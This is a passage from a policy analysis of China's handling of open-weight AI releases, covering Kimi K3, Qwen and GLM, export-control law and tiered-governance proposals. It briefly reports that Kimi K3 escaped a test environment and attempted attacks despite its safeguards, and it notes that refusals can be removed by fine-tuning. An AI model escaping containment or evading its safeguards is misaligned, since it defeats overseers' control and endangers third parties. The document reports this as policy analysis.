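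Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect. The research supports his claim that the method is imperfect better than his claim that it strikes a good balance, since nobody has published a test of how long such a filter would protect a large model against hostile cyber training. In November, an official at China's top economic planning agency said the country intended to embed security measures during development, so Beijing may come to depend on methods like these before anyone has run that test.

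### What could a review before publication catch?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eleven days before it published the weights. The Beijing Municipal Government wrote in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* that the weights would follow "soon", so officials knew publication was coming.

The British and American testing institutes published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, according to Forkast. A week was therefore enough to compare K3's hacking ability with other models' and to find that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If a government had set a clear threshold for cyber ability, it could have used such results to decide whether to allow publication. The institutes had no power to delay Moonshot, which published the weights four days later.

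The gap before the weights were released was too short to find everything. On 6 August, ten days after the model became available to download, Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a test environment. Moonshot released K3's technical report together with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, so outside testers had to begin without it.

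Testers who can use a model only through its hosted service also cannot find out how it would behave after modification, because that requires the weights or at least the developer's help. Casper and colleagues found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

Such a test would probably fit into eleven days, even for K3. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 chip-hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same amount of training would take around 510 chip-hours, or two hours on 256 chips. If the training were only a tenth as efficient, it would still take less than a day. Preparing good training data and trying enough different attacks would take longer than a single training run.

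Acting on a bad result would be harder. If the dangerous material was in the pretraining data, the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch, at enormous cost, while customers waited for the weights. A regulator that wanted filtering would do better to check the data before a large training run, but the regulator could not yet verify afterwards that the developer had used the data it showed. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove what went into a model, but Casper and colleagues say these proofs still require too much computation for trillions of pieces of data.

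A developer could also publish most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the whole model. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a step before full release, but warn that researchers don't yet know how easily users of a large model could reconstruct the missing layers. Splitting the model this way would also make every request slower.

A delay can help defenders even if the review changes nothing in the model. According to noze, Z.ai's register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, and 2,383 were still secret while the projects were being told. More than half came from a single security company, Clouditera, so they were not all the work of GLM-5.3. Two weeks is enough time to send warnings, but probably not for hundreds of projects, many of them run by volunteers, to fix the flaws and get the fixes to users. Epoch AI's later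 attacks on Firefox took advantage of the delay between fixing a flaw and getting the fix to users.

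## Why has Beijing allowed open release?

The Chinese government did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, though Webster thinks it certainly could have. He infers that officials considered the risks acceptable, as they had with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 before it. Analysts point to several benefits for the Chinese state that could outweigh those risks. Developers also had their own reasons to publish, and some would probably have done so without encouragement.

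### Making up for scarce computing power

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. Tests of the models show a lag of only several months, so either the tests overstate Chinese models' abilities or Liang meant that China was two years behind in computing capacity. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

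Publishing weights helps a developer with few chips because other companies can then run the model on their own. Webster notes that such a developer struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. After Moonshot released K3's weights, several hosting companies began selling access to the model, so Moonshot didn't have to meet all the demand itself.

Cheung and Wang also emphasise that developers around the world improve the released models, which helps China make up in software for some of what it lacks in hardware. There is less evidence for this benefit. Foreign developers have made a huge number of derivatives, but Cheung and Wang don't name one that a Chinese lab used in its next flagship model. American developers can study the same weights, and a new flagship still needs its own large training run. Open release therefore probably does more to ease the shortage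 of chips for serving users than the shortage of chips for training models.

### Giving Chinese chipmakers models to optimise for

Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. A Chinese chipmaker that wants to win customers from Nvidia has to show that popular models run well on its own hardware. If a model's weights are public, the chipmaker can adapt its software to that model without asking anyone.

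DeepSeek has encouraged the use of its models on Chinese chips. In August 2025 it released a model in an unusual data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released another model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. She adds that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so these models don't yet tie anyone to Chinese hardware. Liang said that four Huawei chips were needed to match one from Nvidia, and that production was limited.

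The eight chipmakers presumably worked with DeepSeek before the release, since they were ready on release day. If so, they got much of the benefit from private access. Publication also helps smaller chipmakers and independent programmers, but Beijing could support its chip industry without letting the whole world download the weights.

### Winning users and standing abroad

Official documents support the foreign-policy motive more than any other. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for assistance to developing countries, and an August 2025 State Council plan called for strengthening their AI capabilities. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries.

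Cheung and Wang compare the new organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which Beijing began offering development finance a decade earlier. The organisation mainly offers access to models, which its members can already download. In October 2026 the commerce ministry also promised members extra help with the technology exports they need to build up their AI capabilities, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This help is more valuable if China restricts exports to everyone else, so Beijing could tighten its rules and still present itself as generous to developing countries.

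Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that China will gain more than goodwill, because countries that adopt its models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang is not an official, but his argument resembles Sharma's view of the Digital Silk Road, China's long effort to build telecom networks and other digital infrastructure abroad.

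In 2006 the Chinese telecom company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it later had to split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Sharma thinks free weights now serve the purpose that cheap equipment served then, while chips, cloud services and training programmes bring in the money. For example, Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it, and Zhipu (Z.ai) pitches "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road programme.

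The comparison has limits, as Sharma acknowledges, because a downloaded model keeps working without its supplier. These sales also don't prove that selling was anyone's reason for publishing weights. But the motive does explain why private access wouldn't be enough, since Beijing can't win users across the developing world with models that only Chinese companies may hold. Webster adds that cheap open models challenge the high prices of American AI companies, and that this may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent Washington's chip controls.

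### Running models without depending on a provider

A Chinese ministry that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model, and can lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country and under Chinese oversight, but its provider could still cut off access. Cheung and Wang argue that only having the weights removes that risk and lets the ministry test and fine-tune the model offline on classified data. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, the scholar Gu Lingyun described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

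Businesses want this independence too. Zixuan Li, who runs product and AI strategy at Zhipu, says some Chinese companies refuse to send their data to anyone, even Zhipu or Alibaba. In ChinaTalk's November 2025 interview *The Z.ai Playbook*, he says other firms install DeepSeek's models on these companies' own chips.

Beijing could meet this need by having developers license their weights privately to ministries, banks and the armed forces. Private licensing would be less convenient than a public download, and small companies might be left out. But the state could still use models offline under tiered governance, the proposal to keep the most sensitive models inside China.

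### What developers gain and lose

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then switched to open release after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Li told ChinaTalk that Zhipu realised a developer could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from its API and other partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said. He does not mention a government instruction.

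Publishing the weights also helped Zhipu reach Americans who would not use a Chinese company's API. They could run the models on their own chips or through an American host, which kept their data in the United States. One of the interviewers, Nathan Lambert, said that his employer would not let him sign up for such an API at the enterprise level, but that he could work with the models themselves.

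Fame abroad also helps Chinese AI companies at home. Li says Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans post about AI, and Chinese business customers pay attention to a company's global reputation. Zhipu had once neglected foreign markets because it expected to sell directly to Chinese businesses. Webster thinks publicity also helps startups find investors and staff. That seems plausible for recruitment, since Li says big companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba get the first choice of candidates because they pay more. A model that researchers are talking about may help a startup attract people when it can't match those salaries.

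The drawback is that customers can get the same model elsewhere. Li says customers often ask why they should pay for Zhipu's service when they could run the open version themselves. Zhipu tries to offer faster responses and extra tools, and it has found that a subscription for programmers keeps customers from leaving.

Moonshot's staff disagreed about this trade-off. According to The Strategist, technicians told a visitor in May 2026 that the research team favoured open source for what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. Moonshot's licence for K3 is a compromise, because it requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sharma cites reports that the company's paid API revenue tripled after K3's release. The model was new and popular, so we can't tell how much of that growth came from publishing the weights.

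### The dispute inside Alibaba

In theory, Alibaba has more to gain from open models than a startup does. It earns most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out chips, so a customer who runs a free Qwen model on Alibaba's machines still pays Alibaba. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, argued at the 2026 World Government Summit in Dubai that companies with their own cloud business can profit from open models more easily than those that only develop models, according to Alibaba Cloud's summary.

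Cheung and Wang cite a report in the Chinese outlet The Paper that in January 2026 Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management prioritized API revenue. Customers who download Qwen can run it on chips rented from any cloud company, but they have to buy access to a closed Qwen model from Alibaba.

In March Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a prominent supporter of open release, resigned. According to the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, senior managers had been pressing him over the resources spent on open models, and the pressure grew after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that Lin's team was too focused on benchmark rankings and open source, which did nothing for the cloud business. By April Alibaba had released several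 closed models, though the same person said it would keep publishing advanced open models in some areas.

Cheung and Wang suggest that the January dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. That seems to be a mix-up, because the Financial Times and CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) both report that Zhou took over the lab after Lin left.

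Insiders cited in Caixin Global's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026) said that Zhou, rather than Lin alone, had set the open-source strategy, so Zhou's promotion was not simply a defeat for open source. Lin also had other reasons to leave. Alibaba planned to split his team into several units, leaving him much less to manage. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) quotes a source who blamed the departure on Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project. At a staff meeting described in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, Qwen staff asked about restructuring, resources and the choice of future models.

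Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised in a March memo to keep the open-source strategy. CnTechPost reported that the company was then trying to work out how much open models were costing it in API sales. Neither CnTechPost nor the Financial Times mentions any government pressure to close or open the models.

The decision to publish Qwen3.8-Max is harder to interpret. Alibaba announced it on 19 July, two days after Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech, and The Strategist calls the speech the likely reason. But Moonshot had announced K3 on 16 July, and Alibaba may simply have wanted to keep developers from moving to a rival's open model.

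### What might change officials' minds

Webster considers four explanations for why Beijing had not restricted open releases by August 2026. He bases them on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, so they are informed guesses about officials' thinking.

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will act once open models help dissidents, though many people expect it to, because the government already watches the platforms on which anyone would have to organise. He argues that discontent too widespread for the state to suppress would threaten the Party with or without AI. He also notes that Chinese models have some political discipline trained into their weights. That is a weaker safeguard, since people can fine-tune it away much as they remove refusals.

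Webster finds it more likely that cyber threats to Chinese interests would lead to a clampdown. The United States already has stronger models, so Chinese officials would worry more about criminals and other adversaries. A Chinese model that caused a disaster abroad could also damage China's reputation, and Webster compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid. But it is hard to say how capable a model would have to be to alarm Beijing. Chinese computer systems were already very vulnerable to foreign spies and saboteurs, and a better open model most helps attackers who have the skill, money and motive to use it but lack a good enough one.

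The ministry's October proposal supports the cyber explanation. Its spokesperson warned that AI which writes malicious code could threaten national security if non-state groups obtained it. But Global Times reports that the spokesperson also promised quick, automatic licences for open-source releases. ITHome quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim rules and completed open releases within a week. Concern about cyberattacks led Beijing to propose controls without giving up on open release.

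The risk of biological or chemical weapons could also make officials reconsider open release. Webster thinks even a laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen might get leaders' attention. They might then ban the most advanced open releases, or require developers to filter training data and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Research on filtering is more encouraging for biology than for hacking, so officials would have a better case for safeguards over a ban.

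Webster's last explanation is that China benefits from being slightly behind. Beijing has time to block a release, and it can also watch how Washington responds to a new danger and then allow Chinese releases with specific safeguards. Beijing therefore seems to lose little by waiting, but this works only while the Americans stay ahead and disclose what they find.

He also questions why foreigners keep expecting a clampdown. They may assume that Chinese leaders share the fears of Western AI safety researchers, or that the Party must eventually close anything it can't control. If neither assumption is true, Beijing's willingness to allow another open release needs no special explanation.

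### Strategy, tolerance or no decision yet

Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy". Alternatively, officials may have tolerated what companies chose for themselves, or, as Webster believes, they may not have decided how to balance openness and control. Each reading leads to different expectations:

| Reading | If a Chinese lab takes the lead | If a Chinese open model causes serious harm inside China |
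|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strategy | Beijing keeps the best model at home and encourages the release of weaker ones | Beijing restricts the dangerous kind of model and protects other releases |
| Tolerance of companies' choices | The lab decides, and may close the model to sell access | Beijing stops tolerating similar releases and may punish the developer |
| No decision yet | Officials have to choose, and could go either way | Officials improvise, perhaps halting the most advanced releases |

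Beijing's tolerance best explains the early releases. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 probably surprised many Chinese officials, according to Webster, and Zhipu then copied DeepSeek for commercial reasons. ByteDance has kept Doubao closed and Alibaba has moved back and forth between open and closed releases, but there is no sign that Beijing punished either company. According to The Strategist, the chair's statement on AI governance at the July 2026 conference where Xi spoke praised open source but also said governments should "respect enterprise's independent choices".

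But Beijing had encouraged institutions to publish software code since at least 2021, and by 2026 it was using open models in its diplomacy. It seems to have built a strategy on what companies were already doing. That strategy leaves open what should happen to the most capable models. The ministry discussed limits on those models with developers in the same month that Xi praised openness. This fits Webster's reading, but a government whose strategy treated models differently by capability might do the same.

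If a Chinese model did serious harm inside China, we would expect some new restriction under all three readings, so officials' first reaction would be weak evidence for any one of them. How long the restriction lasted and how many models it covered would be better evidence. A government that valued open models as a strategy would have reason to restrict only one type of model, while one that had merely tolerated them would lose less by stopping them all.

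If China took the lead in AI, Beijing would lose much of its reason to risk open release. It could no longer count on the Americans to encounter new dangers first, and publication would give them a better model than their own. In a *People's Daily* article in 2025, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, described open and closed source as "two legs" that serve the ecosystem and safeguard national security. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security analyst Charles Li told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets as Chinese models catch up. Officials who think this way might restrict a model because it is valuable, even if it has never harmed anyone.

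If Alibaba built the world's leading model and kept it closed, we couldn't tell whether Beijing had intervened, since Alibaba would have good commercial reasons not to release it. A startup that led the world and still wanted to release its model's weights would be a much better test of whether Beijing would intervene.

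## What powers did Beijing have over releases, and what had it signalled by September 2026?

Before October 2026, China had no rule specifically about publishing model weights. Officials who wanted to stop a release would have had to use a law meant for something else, such as technology exports or online services, or tell the company not to proceed. There is no public record that they ever stopped one.

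### Export law

China's Foreign Trade Law allows the government to ban or restrict technology exports. The government lists the technologies it controls in its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue), which the commerce ministry manages with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the commerce ministry has added to the Catalogue regularly since 2001. Recent additions have mostly been methods of processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

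In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised content recommendation to the restricted part of the Catalogue. ByteDance then needed a licence to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to a foreign buyer. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July 2026 that China had used the Catalogue to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok.

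The TikTok case shows that Beijing can add software to the Catalogue in the middle of a dispute and so gain a say in a particular deal. But ByteDance would have transferred the algorithm to a known buyer under a contract, and it is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts as an export. China's regulations define technology exports as transfers abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. A paid licence that lets an American hosting company serve Kimi K3 easily fits this definition, but a free upload that anyone in China or abroad can download is harder to fit. Schaefer thought that officials could treat an upload as an export and that some of the Catalogue's wording might already cover weights, but that they could remove the doubt by naming weights explicitly.

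The commerce ministry also keeps a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It controls rare earths through this list, and exporters can apply for a licence to supply one foreign customer or several. Schaefer notes that the ministry had never used the list for anything like model weights. However, the Export Control Law of 2020 lets the ministry require a licence even for an unlisted item if it notifies the exporter of a risk to national security. On paper, such a notice was probably the fastest formal way to stop a particular release, because officials would not have had to revise a list. The law also covers Chinese companies that provide controlled items to foreigners, wording that fits a public upload better than "trade" does.

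Licensing is still an awkward way to control open weights, because once a developer publishes them with permission, neither it nor the ministry can control who receives them. Schaefer also warned that the ministry is slow. Licences for rare earths ran late even when the buyer, the seller and the ministry all wanted the sale. The ministry has no expertise in AI safety, so it would have to rely on another body's tests.

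She compared this with China's reviews of data transfers abroad. The internet regulator had no good definition of safe data, and its officials stopped approving transfers because nobody wanted to be responsible for a major security risk. The resulting problems lasted two and a half years. A new model can lose most of its appeal in six months, so delays in a licensing system could stop releases without anyone deciding to ban them.

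### Rules on services, data and national security

China's main binding rules on language models, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China and exempt those that develop models without doing so. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It must also use training data and base models from lawful sources, as Xinmin Weekly (2025) explains. The magazine reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform responsible for copyright-infringing images from its AI service and ordered it to prevent such images and pay the plaintiff 10,000 yuan.

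A national safety standard that took effect in November 2025 also covers services. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, comes with a warning that the stricter requirements may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

Moonshot therefore had to follow these rules when it offered a Kimi chatbot to people in China, but uploading K3's weights to Hugging Face was not in itself such a service. The rules still gave officials some leverage because Moonshot makes money from its hosted models. A regulator who could suspend those models in China might be able to influence uploads without formal power over them.

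China's data laws restrict the transfer abroad of personal information and of data the state considers important. If people could extract private records from a model's weights, a regulator might argue that publishing the weights sends those records abroad. But data law probably does not cover weights as such, and no regulator appears to have tried to apply it to a release.

The National Security Law of 2015 lets the state review key technologies and other activities that may affect national security, which is broad enough to cover a release of weights. In the summer of 2026, officials discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the law, according to The Straits Times. This suggests they thought the law needed strengthening to deal with such cases. The proposed offence would apply more naturally to employees and spies than to companies that publish their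 own models.

### Informal pressure

Officials may not have needed any of these laws. Chinese developers need government permission to run their services and can expect to deal with the same regulators for years, so they have good reason to do what officials ask.

According to Schaefer, after Washington approved sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, Beijing held back purchases for a while to promote self-sufficiency, although Chinese AI companies were desperate for chips. If Beijing could hold back those purchases, it could surely have stopped a company from publishing a model's weights.

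We know of no case in which Beijing stopped a release, but we can't conclude much from that, because an informal request may leave no public document. We can learn more from the strong models that Chinese companies did publish, because officials could have stopped those releases but didn't.

### The Manus case

Beijing has reversed a transfer of AI technology at least once. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore and makes an AI agent (software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks). According to ChinaTalk, the commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and then the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, led a security review. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase.

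In early June the government also issued rules that tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the authorities had investigated whether Manus and other AI startups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

The Manus case is good evidence that Beijing will act to keep AI technology out of foreign hands, even when that means confronting one of the world's largest companies over a startup that has left China. Schaefer thinks it also changed how Chinese regulators see technology. Chinese companies had produced few leading technologies before, so regulators had given little thought to how to stop one from leaving the country. After the deal, she expected them to give themselves more ways to block such transfers.

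But Meta would have gained much more from buying Manus than anyone gains from downloading a model. It would have acquired the company's staff, its private code and everything it built afterwards, and China would have lost them. When Moonshot publishes a model, it keeps its engineers and training methods, and Chinese companies can use the weights as freely as Meta can. An official could object to the sale of Manus and still be happy with the release of K3, though less so, perhaps, as Chinese models improve. Schaefer says regulators have begun to wonder what foreign companies might extract from open models.

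ChinaTalk says Beijing's action on the Manus sale relied on its authority to review investments, which it could hardly use against an open-weight upload, because an upload has no buyer, price or contract. Export rules that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 would let officials treat a sale like that of Manus as an export of technology.

Timing matters even more. The NDRC issued its order about four months after Meta signed the deal, when Meta could still give up the company. An order issued four months after Moonshot published K3's weights could not have recovered the copies. To stop a release, officials have to decide beforehand, perhaps before anyone has tested the model properly.

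### What were officials and scholars worried about?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, Chinese officials and scholars gave several indications of how they might treat open weights. They had three main worries, which would justify different restrictions:

- Rivals could gain valuable Chinese technology. This is a reason to keep the best models at home, even if they are harmless, while letting Chinese companies use them.
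- Someone could misuse a model, for instance to attack a network or make a weapon. This is a reason to restrict whichever models have the dangerous ability, inside China as well as abroad.
- People could lose control of an AI system. This is mainly a reason to limit what developers build and how they run it.

| Signal | Date | Authority | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Official guidance, not binding | Misuse and loss of human control |
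| Chen Bing's three tiers | May 2026 | A scholar's proposal at a court's roundtable | Loss of technology, with some concern about misuse |
| Huang Li's list of models barred from publication | 2026 | A scholar's proposal in a journal | Misuse |
| Commerce ministry's talks with developers | June and July 2026 | Officials with power over exports, but no decision | Loss of technology, with fear of cyberattack in the background |
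| Xi Jinping's speech | 17 July 2026 | China's leader, but no specific rule | Misuse and loss of human control |

These worries can be hard to tell apart in Chinese documents because Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes the growing belief among Western researchers that China now shares their idea of AI safety. In China the word also covers political control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules.

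### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI, guided the work on the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two organisations under the administration published the second version on 15 September 2025, with contributions from research institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. In its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the administration calls the framework a technical document.

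Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The drafters say that a flaw in an open base model can spread to the many products people build on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" by starting from an open one. They recommend only that developers and regulators do more to assess how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this recommendation unsatisfying, and it would not have prevented any release.

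The drafters' advice on weapons is more useful for open models. They worry that terrorists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and recommend keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. Developers can do this before release, and research on biology suggests that the protection partly persists afterwards. For loss of human control, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Those could work on a hosted model, but Beijing could not use them to stop a copy of K3 running on a private server in Brazil.

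Some scientists involved in Chinese AI policy take loss of control seriously. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework's main aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, according to China Daily (2025). His commentary appeared on the regulator's website. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, was looking for encouraging statements, and we cannot infer from a scientist's warning what the commerce ministry will do.

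Framework 2.0 could still lead to binding rules. Regulators published the first version in September 2024, and four months later one of the organisations behind it drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025 the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. But Geopolitechs says the Cyberspace Administration has become cautious about new binding laws since it issued the generative AI measures, and prefers to exert influence by updating the framework each year. According to Cheung and Wang, tiered governance was still not part of legislation by August 2026, eleven months after the second version came out.

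### Scholars' proposals for tiered governance

Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, presented the clearest version of tiered governance at the May 2026 roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. He proposed three levels of control:

1. Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file information about it with regulators.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
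3. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would open it only in a limited way under strict control.

The proposal would be hard to apply to a model like Kimi K3, which is both general-purpose and close to the frontier. Under the first rule Moonshot would only have to submit some information, but under the second it might wait months for permission. In Cheung and Wang's account, Chen gave no test for choosing between the two. He also seems to have had more than one worry, since an export control on "strategic" technology protects China's position against rivals, while a security assessment could also cover dangerous abilities.

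Huang Li, another scholar, wants the government to keep a negative list that would bar developers from publishing a model if people could use its weights to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. If regulators took the part about vulnerabilities literally, it would cover most of the strongest models that Chinese companies released in 2026. GLM-5.3, for example, is good at finding such flaws. Regulators would need a threshold, perhaps based on how difficult the vulnerabilities are to find or how much harm an attacker could do with them.

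Neither proposal was government policy. A summary of the roundtable appeared in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, which made the discussion sound more authoritative than it was. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the court's own guidelines on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, cover fault, platform liability and the burden of proof. Courts can apply those 24 articles to cases, whereas Chen's tiers aren't binding on anyone. A major state fund for social science supported Huang's research, but that doesn't mean that officials agree with her.

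Tiered governance has wide support among legal scholars. Cheung and Wang name several others who argue for it, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of a Model Law on AI at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The draft's full title describes it as a proposal by experts, and the legislature did not commission it. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, explained the reasoning for tiers to a national audience. The broadcaster may have been preparing the public for a new policy or just explaining an idea that was already in the news.

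### The commerce ministry's talks with developers

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Its three unnamed sources said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had taken part and that the talks also covered the companies' unreleased models. NDRC officials also attended. Two of the sources said the participants had considered limits on both closed and more open models. One said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups.

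These talks are a stronger signal than the scholars' proposals because the officials had the power to act. They are also less certain, because the only public accounts of them are anonymous. The sources did not know when, or whether, any restrictions would take effect, and two thought the restrictions might apply only to future models.

The subjects of the talks suggest that officials were mainly worried about losing technology. Theft, foreign funding and access from abroad all concern who benefits from Chinese AI. On the Trivium China Podcast, host Andrew Polk cited a Financial Times report that the regulators had also discussed transfers of training data and weights abroad, and whether foreign factories should make chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Restrictions in these areas would not stop a criminal in China from misusing a Chinese model.

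Anthropic's Mythos worried Chinese officials for a different reason. Two of Reuters' sources said officials feared that the model could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. Restricting Chinese models would not prevent that. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that China needed its own Mythos, which would mean building a stronger model. His company sells security products to the Chinese government, so he has an interest in this argument, but his proposal at least addresses the threat directly.

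Mythos could still make officials more willing to restrict Chinese models. It showed them that a language model can be valuable to a state in a cyber conflict, and that the American government was prepared to limit who could use one. The Strategist mentions estimates that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months from building something similar. If a Chinese company then wanted to publish the weights, Beijing would have to worry about giving away an advantage and arming people who might attack China.

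### Did Xi's speech settle the question?

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This was part of the first of his four points on international AI development. In the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to "guard against misuse" and keep AI under human control. He did not say whether companies should publish their most capable models.

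Some observers took the speech as a firm endorsement of open weights. Schaefer stressed that Xi had listed openness first, because Chinese leaders often give their principles in order of priority. Trivium concluded that China had "no intention of taking a step back" from open source and would keep sharing its models with other countries.

Webster argues that Xi left the balance between openness and control undecided. He compares the first two points with Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. The generative AI measures similarly commit to giving development and security equal emphasis. In Webster's view, Beijing recognises that the two can conflict but insists on having both. Xi's support for openness therefore doesn't show what he would do about a model that officials considered dangerous.

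Schaefer and Webster disagree less than these summaries suggest. Schaefer also expected a sharp increase in regulation, and had no doubt that Beijing would try to control releases in some way. She guessed that companies would offer a new model online immediately but publish the weights only after a strict security assessment or licensing process. China would then remain committed to open source in general, but officials could block a particular model. This outcome would also fit Webster's view that Beijing might respond to new dangers by requiring safeguards without ending open releases.

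They differ on how much Xi had already decided. Webster has the better case, because Xi favoured openness and demanded security in general terms but did not say what to do when the two conflict. He was also speaking at an international conference where China was offering developing countries help with AI, which would have been a strange place to announce that the best Chinese models might not be released abroad.

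### What happened after the talks?

Chinese companies kept publishing strong models that summer. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on 27 July, less than three weeks after Reuters reported the talks. In August Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max and Z.ai published GLM-5.3, although both had attended the talks. Whatever officials had told them did not prevent those releases.

Officials may still have influenced the timing. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights closely resembles what Schaefer predicted in July, though the company also had its own reason to be careful, given the model's hacking ability. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash's weights with almost no delay in September, which suggests that officials had not begun to require such a delay from every developer.

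## What would China's October 2026 draft export rules do to open release?

In July 2026 Kendra Schaefer suggested that Beijing could remove any doubt about whether an upload counts as an export by naming model weights in the Catalogue. Beijing proposed to do so on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add the core technology of the country's largest and best AI models to it. Developers could still publish nearly all of these models, but they would have to file with the state first. The main exception is AI that writes malicious code, and it is hard to tell which models this would cover.

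### What took effect and what was only proposed

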